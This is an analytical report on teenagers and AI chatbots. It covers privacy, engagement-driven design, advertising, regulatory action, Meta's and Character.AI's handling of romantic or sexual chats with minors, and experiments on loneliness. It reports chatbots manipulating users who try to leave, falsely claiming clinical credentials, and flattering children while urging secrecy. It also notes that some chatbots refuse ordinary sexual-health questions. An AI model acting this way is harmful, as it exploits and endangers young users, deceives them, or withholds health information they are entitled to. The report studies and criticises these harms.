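Lessons often leave gaps too. In Sex Education Forum's *Young People's RSE Poll 2025* (2025), 52% of 1,001 people aged 16 and 17 rated their relationships and sex education as good or very good. The same proportion had learnt nothing, or not enough, about how to reach local sexual health services. A chatbot could help young people find these services, provided it looked up each clinic's current opening hours and age rules.

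Teenagers also get misinformation from sources other than chatbots. The Irish Examiner's *Irish pupils relying on social media and AI for sexual health advice* reports that almost two-thirds of pupils in an education programme believed that contraception can cause infertility. Fergal Malone, an obstetrician who helps lead the programme, blames social media and AI. But when the newspaper's reporter asked ChatGPT whether the pill causes infertility, it correctly answered no.

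Privacy is a large part of the appeal of asking a chatbot about sex. Brook's *Asking AI About Sex and Relationships*, guidance from a British sexual health charity, notes that a young person may be less embarrassed to ask a chatbot than a teacher, parent or doctor. Sex Education Forum found that teenagers ranked AI as the second least embarrassing source of information, after a friend they mostly knew in person. Fathers were the most embarrassing, followed by mothers. Even so, teenagers chose school as the most helpful source.

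However, the company that runs a chatbot can see questions that a young person hides from a parent. Kaleva and colleagues interviewed 18 American adults aged 18 to 45 who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most accepted the privacy risks in return for useful answers, but they were more cautious about abortion, since in some states digital records could become evidence in a prosecution. Few took any precautions beyond limiting what they disclosed or deleting their data. A 16-year-old in such a state may have the strongest reason to avoid asking an adult, and may also face the most serious consequences if someone else obtains the conversation.

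## Studies of design that prolongs use and earns money from it

A company can profit from private conversations in which teenagers ask about sex, mood or medicine. It can sell subscriptions or extra features, show advertisements, or use the conversations to improve its model. Each of these gives it some reason to want longer or more intimate conversations, though the incentives have limits.

| Source of income | How longer or more intimate conversations can pay | What limits the incentive |
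|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | A user who is attached to a character is less likely to cancel | Every reply costs computing power, so on a flat fee a subscriber who talks for hours earns the company less than one who talks for minutes |
| In-app purchases | A user who reaches a limit in the middle of an emotional conversation may pay to continue | Many teenagers can't pay without a parent |
| Advertising | More messages leave room for more ads, and personal details help in choosing them | Advertisers may not want to appear beside talk of self-harm |
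| Training data | Long, frank conversations show which replies people respond to | Laws and company policies can restrict the use of children's data |

Companion apps often combine several ways of earning money. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied six popular ones. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads, and all but the wellness app Flourish sold premium add-ons.

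Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) describe one documented case in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*: the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. They suggest that commercial incentives also contribute to other traits, such as the lack of any natural end to a relationship with a chatbot, but they offer these links as hypotheses to test. An incentive alone does not prove that a company designed its product to prolong conversations.

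### Replies to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12 to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and the rate rose above half among some of the longest conversations. An app can recognize a farewell as a sign that the user is about to leave and try to change their mind.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user. After four exchanges they sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each of the six apps. Two of the researchers then classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

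Five of the apps gave manipulative replies: PolyBuzz in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for these five. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose), gave none, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, is also one of the mildest, and friends often do the same. Without it, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative. A teenager who had one conversation a day with apps like these, and said goodbye as often as the users in the three collections, would get a manipulative reply roughly one to three times a month.

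The audit by De Freitas and colleagues documents what the apps wrote but leaves the cause open. A developer may have instructed the characters to delay goodbyes, or training may have favoured replies that kept people talking. But a model trained on romantic fiction might write a clingy goodbye without either, and users create many of Character.AI's characters. Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid such replies, but Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose as well as income, so the comparison can't show that the business model is responsible.

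### How far the replies prolong a conversation

In the first of three experiments, 1,161 US adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Reply in the experiment | Average time after the goodbye | Average messages after the goodbye |
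|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary farewell) | – | Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | Complains that the two were just getting to know each other | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | Claims to exist only for the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | Protests that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
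| Fear of missing out | 16% | Announces that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | 13% | Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – |

The shares in the audit add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

All five replies prolonged the conversation. The paper's best-known result is an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages people sent after the chatbot said it had one more thing to say. The increase is so large because people sent almost nothing after an ordinary farewell. In absolute terms, they stayed about 80 seconds longer and sent three or four messages averaging about five words each.

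Some of this effect may not come from manipulation. The ordinary farewell closed the conversation, while "one more thing" left it unfinished. A friendly question about the user's evening might also have kept people there for a minute, but the experiment did not test one. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have had less reason to leave than someone who needs to sleep.

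However, the extra time does not seem to have been enjoyable, and enjoyment explained none of the increase. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages after each of the five replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written back after a manipulative reply. In three quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many apologised or reassured the chatbot.

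The second experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. In the third, 1,137 adults read a short exchange and rated the fictional company behind it. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the chatbot begged the user to stay, 74 after it described holding the user back and 43 after it promised one more thing. A company that monitored complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to drop this last tactic, which was the most effective.

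All participants in the three experiments were adults, with average ages between 42 and 46, so the results do not measure the effect on teenagers. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that adolescents may be more vulnerable because of their stage of development. He proposes that a chatbot's simulated distress makes users want to look after it, so leaving feels like abandoning someone in need.

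The first experiment gives this theory little support. Begging the user to stay was among the least effective tactics, and guilt did not explain why participants stayed. But they had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas predicts a stronger effect in people who are already attached. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found accounts of guilt and obligation in Reddit posts about companion chatbots, even from users who knew that the chatbot was artificial. A classifier had labelled the posts as likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample can't show how common such guilt is.

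### Other features that can prolong use

**Memory** is useful because a user with asthma does not have to mention it in every conversation. It also makes it harder to switch to a rival chatbot, which will not have the user's history. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that memory limits, subscriptions, outages and changes of model can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. If an app charges for a longer memory, for example, a teenager may feel that they are paying to stop a friend from forgetting them. But companies would have good reason to build memory even if nobody became attached, so the feature alone is little evidence of their motives.

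**Paid intimacy** is harder to assess because the audit recorded that five of the apps sold premium add-ons, but not how many of these offered romance or affection. De Freitas summarises research which found that when Replika removed erotic role-play, its users' posts showed more sadness and a stronger sense of loss than posts about a major ChatGPT update. This suggests that intimacy can make people attached to a product, which would give a company reason to charge for intimacy. However, the posts came from Replika's users in general, and sexual content may attract minors differently.

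**Claims to be a clinician** are well documented. In Clark's test, a Character.AI "psychologist" claimed to be a real licensed therapist. State attorneys general say users have also discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with the site's "therapist" and "physician" characters (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). A false credential probably makes teenagers more likely to confide in the chatbot and believe its answers. The claim may come from a user's description of the character or from a model that stays in role when someone asks if it is human, and the company can block it in either case.

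**Unprompted messages, notifications and streaks** affect people who have already left the conversation. A character might send a message saying it misses the user, while a streak counts consecutive days of use and makes a missed day feel like a loss. The farewell experiments did not test these features. Their effect could be larger than an extra minute of use because they can recur every day, or smaller because users can ignore notifications or turn them off. The motive also depends on the content, since the same technology can send a reminder to take medicine, which clearly serves the user's health, or a lonely character's message at midnight, which does not clearly do so.

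### Advertising and health disclosures

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI chooses them by the topic of the current conversation rather than from past chats or memories, according to Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026).

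*ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that OpenAI excludes accounts of people under 18 and sensitive conversations from advertising. It adds that separate systems select ads and write answers, and that advertisers can't influence the answers. If so, a company that sells acne cream can't pay OpenAI to have ChatGPT recommend it in a reply, but it may be able to place a labelled ad underneath.

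A 15-year-old whom OpenAI's software classifies as an adult could still see ads matched to a question about their skin or weight. OpenAI can also change which topics it treats as too sensitive for ads. It now allows some health ads and changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). Some questions are hard to classify as sensitive or not. For example, a boy who asks about protein powder may hate his body, or he may only want to buy some.

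A company that shows no ads to minors can still store what they disclose. US health privacy law applies to doctors and insurers but generally does not cover what someone types into a consumer chatbot. The main federal law on children's online data protects only those under 13. The privacy of a 14-year-old who tells a chatbot about an eating disorder therefore depends largely on the company's privacy policy and state law.

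### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they earn money from engagement, approve characters, check for harm to children, and use or share what people disclose in conversation. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued the orders as part of a general study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

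As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study. Its questions are well suited to finding out why a company built a feature, because the answers could include test results and internal decisions that outside researchers can't see. But the FTC didn't send orders to much of the companion market. Of the five apps that gave manipulative goodbyes, only Character.AI belongs to a company that received an order.

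The FTC has since confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, but it declined to give details, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. The investigation seems separate from the 2025 study, which did not include Anthropic.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and began looking for a buyer. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the treatment of users' data, but the draft sale contract omitted all of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). A $10 million bid in November depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without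 users' further consent. The company's privacy promises would have ended when the sale closed, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the plan. Constantin reports that it covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The buyer would also receive users' IP addresses, which can help to identify them, and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to flagged users. The attorneys general pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. They also objected that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella reports that Maryland's attorney general said children had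 trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

The terms announced in December are better for minors. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. The company rejects reports that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will keep running the service, and the remaining users' chats will be transferred so that they can keep using their accounts. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

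The announcement does not say whether anyone will delete the excluded data. The buyer may still receive chats from children who count as adults because they gave a false date of birth, or from people who confided in a character at 16 and have since turned 18. The winning bid excluded minors' data but was still worth over $32 million, more than three times the November bid, so the company evidently did not need to include that data to attract a buyer.

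### Does time spent reflect value?

People may talk to chatbots for a long time because they benefit from it. De Freitas cites experiments in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a stranger. Another study, however, found that daily texting with a human peer helped more. De Freitas also cites a 21-day trial with 183 participants in which word games were more habit-forming than a companion chatbot.

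Character.AI's decision in 2025 to end open-ended chat for under-18s is also evidence against the view that it cared only about keeping minors' attention. The company called the measures "extraordinary steps". But by then, lawsuits and public criticism had made its young users a liability as well as a source of income.

The argument that users stay because they value the chatbot is more convincing when a lonely 17-year-old chooses to spend an hour with it, since they may be getting comfort they would miss. It is much weaker for the minute after a goodbye, when most people who write back repeat that they want to leave. Both can happen on the same app, so total time spent can't show whether it is exploiting its users. Asking users how long they had meant to stay and whether they were glad they stayed longer would be more informative.

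Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, favours parental controls and targeted safeguards over bans that would cut children off from useful tools. A rule against chatbots manipulating children into staying when they say goodbye seems to fit this approach, because it would not make the chatbots less helpful.

### What would show exploitation of minors

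The farewell audit did not test whether apps treat minors differently from adults. Researchers could repeat it with two sets of accounts, one whose messages make clear that the user is 14 and one that seems to belong to an adult. If the 14-year-old's accounts received as many manipulative replies to goodbyes as the adult's, the app would be failing to adjust to a child, and a higher number would be much stronger evidence of exploitation. A similar comparison could test whether ads reach teenagers, building on work such as Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa's *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, which examines who sees ads.

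Measuring the effect on teenagers is harder because deliberately manipulating them would be unethical. But a company whose app already manipulates them could remove the tactic for a random half of its teenage users. If that half ended their chats sooner, slept longer and felt no worse than the other half, it would show that the tactic had been taking up teenagers' time and reducing their sleep without helping them.

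Companies often run such comparisons for commercial reasons, so some of the evidence may already exist. Their records could show whether staff knew that a feature kept minors talking after they had tried to leave, and whether the company left the feature in place anyway. Payment records could show whether teenagers tend to buy subscriptions or extra messages just after disclosing distress. The FTC can demand these documents, and suits by state attorneys general may also uncover some.

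## Evidence on sexual and romantic conversations with minors

Some of Meta's internal records, now public, show that the company allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Outside tests show that other companies' chatbots have also done so. Much less is known about how many minors have had such conversations, or how the conversations affected them.

### Meta's content standards

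In August 2025, Reuters disclosed a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out the replies that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, reports that the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Another rule let Meta AI, the company's general assistant, write false content, including false medical information, if it stated that the content was untrue.

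Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and said that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document.

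The standards seem unlikely to have been a simple mistake. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The separate rule for children under 13 also suggests that someone had thought about where to set the limit. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter to Meta that the standards repeatedly used children in their examples, even though the company supposedly bars children from its platforms.

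The standards show what Meta was willing to accept, which may differ from what its chatbots usually wrote. Under the standards, an acceptable reply was not necessarily an ideal one. But if graders accept romantic talk with a child, training does little to discourage it. Before the disclosure, The Wall Street Journal had also reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers.

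### What Meta's staff knew

Further documents became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters story, describes emails and messages from early 2024, when Meta released its companion chatbots. Safety staff objected to companions that could engage in sexual and romantic interactions. In March 2024 two employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

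Zuckerberg's position is less certain because he wrote none of the messages cited in the filing. One employee relayed that he wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens" and to stop adults from having romances with characters under 18. Stone argued that these instructions undercut New Mexico's case, but they are compatible with the state's main complaint. A ban on explicit talk for younger teenagers would still allow romantic talk with a 14-year-old, and perhaps explicit talk with a 17-year-old.

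A New Mexico jury found against Meta in spring 2026, according to NYU CCS's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). The suit concerned sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram generally, so the verdict is not clear evidence about chatbots.

### What Meta has changed

Meta made its first changes within weeks of the Reuters report. The Decoder (2025) reports that the company restricted minors to characters focused on education and creativity, and that a spokeswoman admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Mosseri and Wang (2025) then announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that replies to teenagers would follow a standard inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over, and promised that parents would be able to turn off private chats with characters.

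In January 2026, before those controls arrived, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause covers users who give a teenage birthday and those whom Meta's software flags as likely teenagers, but they can still use the Meta AI assistant. Meta made the announcement days before the New Mexico trial and gave no date for the characters' return (Fortune, 2026).

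Since October 2026, parents who turn on supervision have been able to see which topics their child raised in the Meta AI app over the past seven days, but not the conversations themselves. They can also choose a stricter content setting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). This list may not reveal much about romantic talk. For example, if a boy spends an hour discussing a film with a chatbot that calls him its boyfriend, the list might show only "films".

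### Tests with children's accounts

In 2025 two US campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI with accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 (ParentsTogether Action, *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, 2025). Adult researchers chose ten popular characters to suit each child's interests and talked to each character for 15 minutes, stating the child's age in the first five minutes. They dropped characters that gave repetitive or perfunctory replies and held longer conversations with the remaining 26.

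In about 50 hours, the researchers counted 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes. They sorted them into five categories with help from Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician.

| Category | Harmful replies | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | 15% |
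| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

All the conversations in the largest category involved characters with adult personas. Some of these characters simulated sexual acts with an account whose user had said they were a child. Others flattered the child, described the relationship as special, or told the child to hide it from their parents.

The 44% is a share of harmful replies, not of conversations. The researchers counted each harmful reply separately, so a character that stayed in a sexual scene for 20 replies would have added 20 to the total. The 296 replies could therefore have come from many characters or mostly from a few.

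The method probably also raised the count, because the researchers dropped the dull characters, spent most of their time with the more forthcoming ones and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. But children are also likely to abandon dull characters, and a curious 13-year-old may well bring up sex. A character should not respond with sexual role-play when the user is known to be a child, whoever raises the subject. The groups published full transcripts, so readers can judge the replies themselves.

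Character.AI had announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, several months before the test. The results suggest that those features often failed even when both the account and the conversation gave the child's age. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* also reports that testers easily got around Character.AI's protections for teenagers. When the campaigners created a character, it became public immediately, apparently without any safety review.

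The company's most significant response came later in 2025, when it decided to end open-ended chat for minors. ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* links the decision to events that had drawn attention to young users' safety. Parents had also sued the company over deaths and sexual exploitation, so the test was at most one of several causes.

In SAFE-Teen, giving chatbots instructions for talking to teenagers prevented most of the failures in romantic and sexual conversations. Companies can also test for these failures on a much larger scale than campaign groups can. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex.

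### Unwanted advances and chosen romance

Researchers posed as children in these tests, but Reddit posts give some idea of what real users experience. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 posts, probably by teenagers, and found that one recurring complaint was "role drift", in which a character turns romantic or sexual when the user doesn't want it to. For example, a girl might start a detective story and find that her fictional partner keeps trying to kiss her. The researchers also cite earlier work in which sexualised exchanges continued after a user had disclosed being a minor.

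These complaints show that some users do not want the sexual content they get, which undermines the defence that chatbots only follow the user's lead. They don't show how often users get unwanted sexual content, because a sample of posts about attachment and overuse will miss many users who stopped using the app after one unwanted advance. The researchers also had no conversation records to check whether the user or the chatbot had steered the story towards romance.

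Other teenagers seek out romance with chatbots. Berkane and colleagues compared 1,489 posts from Reddit communities for teenagers with 139 from communities for parents, all about young people's use of AI companions. Romantic or sexual use came up in 25% of the teenagers' posts and 36% of the parents'. Sexual content came up as a risk in 6% of the teenagers' posts and 47% of the parents'. So at least about three quarters of the teenagers' posts on romantic or sexual use did not present it as a risk.

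Berkane and colleagues attribute the gap to parents noticing explicit messages more readily than a conversation about a quarrel with a friend, which looks ordinary. The gap could also arise because parents post mainly when something has alarmed them, or because teenagers who enjoy a romantic story do not consider it harmful. Those teenagers may be right about some stories and wrong about others. A 17-year-old who writes a mild love story with a chatbot is in a very different position from a 12-year-old whose chatbot plays an adult and demands secrecy.

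The 25% is a share of posts, so it can't show what share of minors have had such conversations. Broad survey questions don't show this either. For example, the "not okay" content some children reported to Common Sense Media could have been violent rather than sexual. A useful survey would ask separately about romance the child chose, sexual talk the child started, and unwanted advances.

### Proposed effects on sexual development

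Critics fear that sexual conversations with chatbots could distort young people's ideas of consent, make coercion seem normal, cause shame, or make it easier for adults to groom them. There is some evidence that chatbots produce messages that could do this, but the claims about lasting effects rest mostly on inference.

| Proposed harm | How it could happen | Evidence from chatbots | What remains inference |
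|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted ideas of consent | A character is always willing, so a teenager gets no practice in noticing reluctance | Testers met adult characters that presented sex or romance with a child as acceptable | That teenagers carry these ideas into relationships, an argument borrowed from research on pornography |
| Normalised coercion | A character keeps pressing after a refusal, or uses threats | Users complain of unwanted advances, and some characters in the Character.AI test threatened violence to keep a relationship secret | That users become more likely to accept or apply pressure |
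| Shame | A young person regrets the conversation or fears discovery | Reddit users describe guilt and distress about companions, though not specifically about sexual talk | That sexual conversations cause lasting shame |
| Easier grooming by people | Secrecy and romance with an adult come to seem ordinary | Characters flattered children's accounts and told them to hide relationships | That these children are less likely to recognise an abuser |

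Research on pornography is an imperfect guide to the effects of chatbots because a chatbot, unlike a video, addresses the user and adapts to what they write. This could make its messages more persuasive. But the user can also change the story or object, and a well-designed chatbot could respect a refusal, which would give a shy teenager useful practice in saying no. It is therefore hard to predict from this research whether a chatbot's effect would be larger or smaller than pornography's.

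The characters' flattery and demands for secrecy resemble the way abusers groom children. A child who has learnt from a chatbot that such secrets are normal could plausibly miss the same warning sign in a person. Testing this would require following children over time. The Character.AI test also found characters presented as young children, and the campaigners raise, as a question for further research, whether offenders could use them to practise grooming.

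Researchers cannot ethically assign minors to sexual conversations, but they could study changes companies have already made. Meta paused its AI characters for teenagers worldwide at about the same time. If a survey had asked the same teenagers about consent and pressure before and after the pause, researchers could check whether heavy users' views changed more than those of teenagers who had never used the characters. The pause also removed friendly characters, so even a clear difference would not prove that sexual talk was the cause.

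### Role-play and sex education

Sexual role-play, in which the chatbot acts as a partner, differs from sex education, in which it explains something the young person needs to know. A 14-year-old who writes that her boyfriend keeps asking for sex and she doesn't want it needs to be told frankly that she can refuse, that continued pressure is wrong, and that a trusted adult or a helpline can support her. A filter that blocks any message about sex would withhold that answer, and it could also miss a chatbot character that courts her without using sexual words.

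Some chatbots already decline ordinary questions about sexual health, possibly because of such filters. Saha and colleagues cite a test on young people's conversations with AI in which even the best moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges. Stricter settings would probably catch more of these but also block more health questions.

Film ratings are a poor guide here because they were designed for entertainment. Clear instructions on how to use a condom might seem out of place in a film for 13-year-olds, yet a 15-year-old may need them. A better rule would restrict the chatbot's role rather than the subject. The chatbot could never act as a minor's romantic or sexual partner, but it could answer questions about bodies, contraception and consent. A test of this rule should count both the romantic advances a chatbot makes and the health questions it refuses, because otherwise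 a chatbot that refused to discuss sex at all would get a perfect score.

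## Experiments on people who use chatbots

Suppose a survey finds that teenagers who talk to a companion chatbot every day are lonelier than those who don't. The chatbot may have made them lonely, they may have turned to it because they were already lonely, or a move to a new school may have caused both. A randomised experiment can separate these explanations because it assigns people to groups by chance. If the groups are large enough, people who were already lonely or had just moved will be spread about evenly between them. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the cause is probably whatever the researchers assigned. This is how the farewell experiments could show that certain messages kept adults talking.

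Random assignment doesn't extend to anything participants choose for themselves, so if they decide how long to talk, comparing heavy users with light users is little better than a survey. The result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. A companion chatbot might relieve loneliness more than an evening alone would, but less than a phone call to a friend.

### A warm style and a transparent one

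Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) ran one of the few experiments with minors, *I am here for you*. They recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the US, with children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read the same two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot says it cares and promises, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the "transparent" version, it points out that AI has no feelings and describes what many students experience. Both versions encourage the student to talk to the group.

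| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The adolescents probably found the transparent style somewhat less helpful than the other style, although they still rated it well. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles were similarly helpful, because the gap in helpfulness was not statistically significant in their adjusted analysis. But that gap (0.41) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which they treat as real, and a simple comparison of the averages suggests that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

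The transparent chatbot also sounded stilted, calling itself "AI" in the third person and citing research, so some adolescents may have disliked its manner rather than its honesty. A friendly chatbot that also said it had no feelings might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

When asked which chatbot they would rather use, 67% of the adolescents chose the relational one and 14% the transparent one, while the rest liked both equally. Parents were more cautious when choosing for their child; 53% chose the relational chatbot and 29% the transparent one. These figures leave out 27 adolescents who wanted to talk to neither chatbot and a few who were unsure.

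The adolescents who preferred the relational style were more stressed and anxious than those who preferred the transparent one. The scales have an average of 50, and about two thirds of young people score between 40 and 60. The relational group averaged 55.8 for stress and 51.3 for anxiety, while the transparent group averaged 51.6 and 44.9. Parents also rated family relationships as poorer in the relational group (46.6 compared with 51.9). This group had poorer relationships with other children than adolescents who liked both styles equally, but not clearly poorer than the transparent group. Depressive symptoms did not differ clearly.

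Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, and their anxiety was unusually low, while anxiety in the relational group was close to average. The difference may therefore be due more to a few calm adolescents than to troubled ones. Stress was not randomly assigned, so the experiment can't show that it causes adolescents to prefer warm chatbots. Participants gave their preferences after a few minutes of reading, without talking to a chatbot, and their health was not tracked over time. Still, if distressed adolescents do tend to choose the warmer style, an app that lets users pick a personality will give its strongest expressions of affection to those most likely to become dependent.

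### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer and larger experiment on loneliness and dependence in adults. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 people, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means compulsive use with bad consequences.

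Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both. Taking part in a study can also affect participants. In a week-long experiment described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell gradually in the comparison group as well as among people who talked to a chatbot, possibly because the researchers' daily check-ins felt caring.

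In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less and had more problematic use, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the link may not be causal. For example, a breakup in the second week could make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to ChatGPT for longer, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not account for that. Daily use also covered a narrow range, with an average of about five minutes and a maximum under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers who talk to a character for three hours a night.

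Random assignment to voice or text makes that comparison look more reliable, but adjusting it for time spent could make text look worse than it is. At the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though by no more than about a tenth of a point on scales of four or five points. However, the voices also led people to talk for longer, with 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice compared with 4.4 for text. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares an unusually keen text user with a typical voice user.

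Neugnot-Cerioli cautions that these findings do not automatically apply to adolescents, but takes them as support for the idea that very human-like chatbots may harm this age group. The trial supports that idea only weakly. Longer use was associated with worse outcomes, but at average levels of use, people who used the engaging voice, which was designed to be more expressive, did no worse than those who used text.

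### Compared with games, diaries and other people

The MIT and OpenAI trial had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so it could not show how using one compares with not using one. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships.

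This result is reassuring about large effects over three weeks, but the trial could have missed smaller ones. With about 78 people in each group, it would reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) or more. The participants also had not sought out Replika, and the researchers asked them not to tell it anything sensitive. A teenager who downloads a companion chatbot because they are unhappy may use it very differently.

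After one and two weeks, Replika users did express a stronger wish for company and support than people playing word games, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Talking to a chatbot might remind people that they want company, though this could also be a chance result among many comparisons.

Participants who saw Replika as more human-like also reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano say this may be a concern because the people who most wanted company were also more likely to see the chatbot as human-like. But these participants' scores on a separate scale of social health were no different, so any benefit they felt may not have extended to the rest of their social lives.

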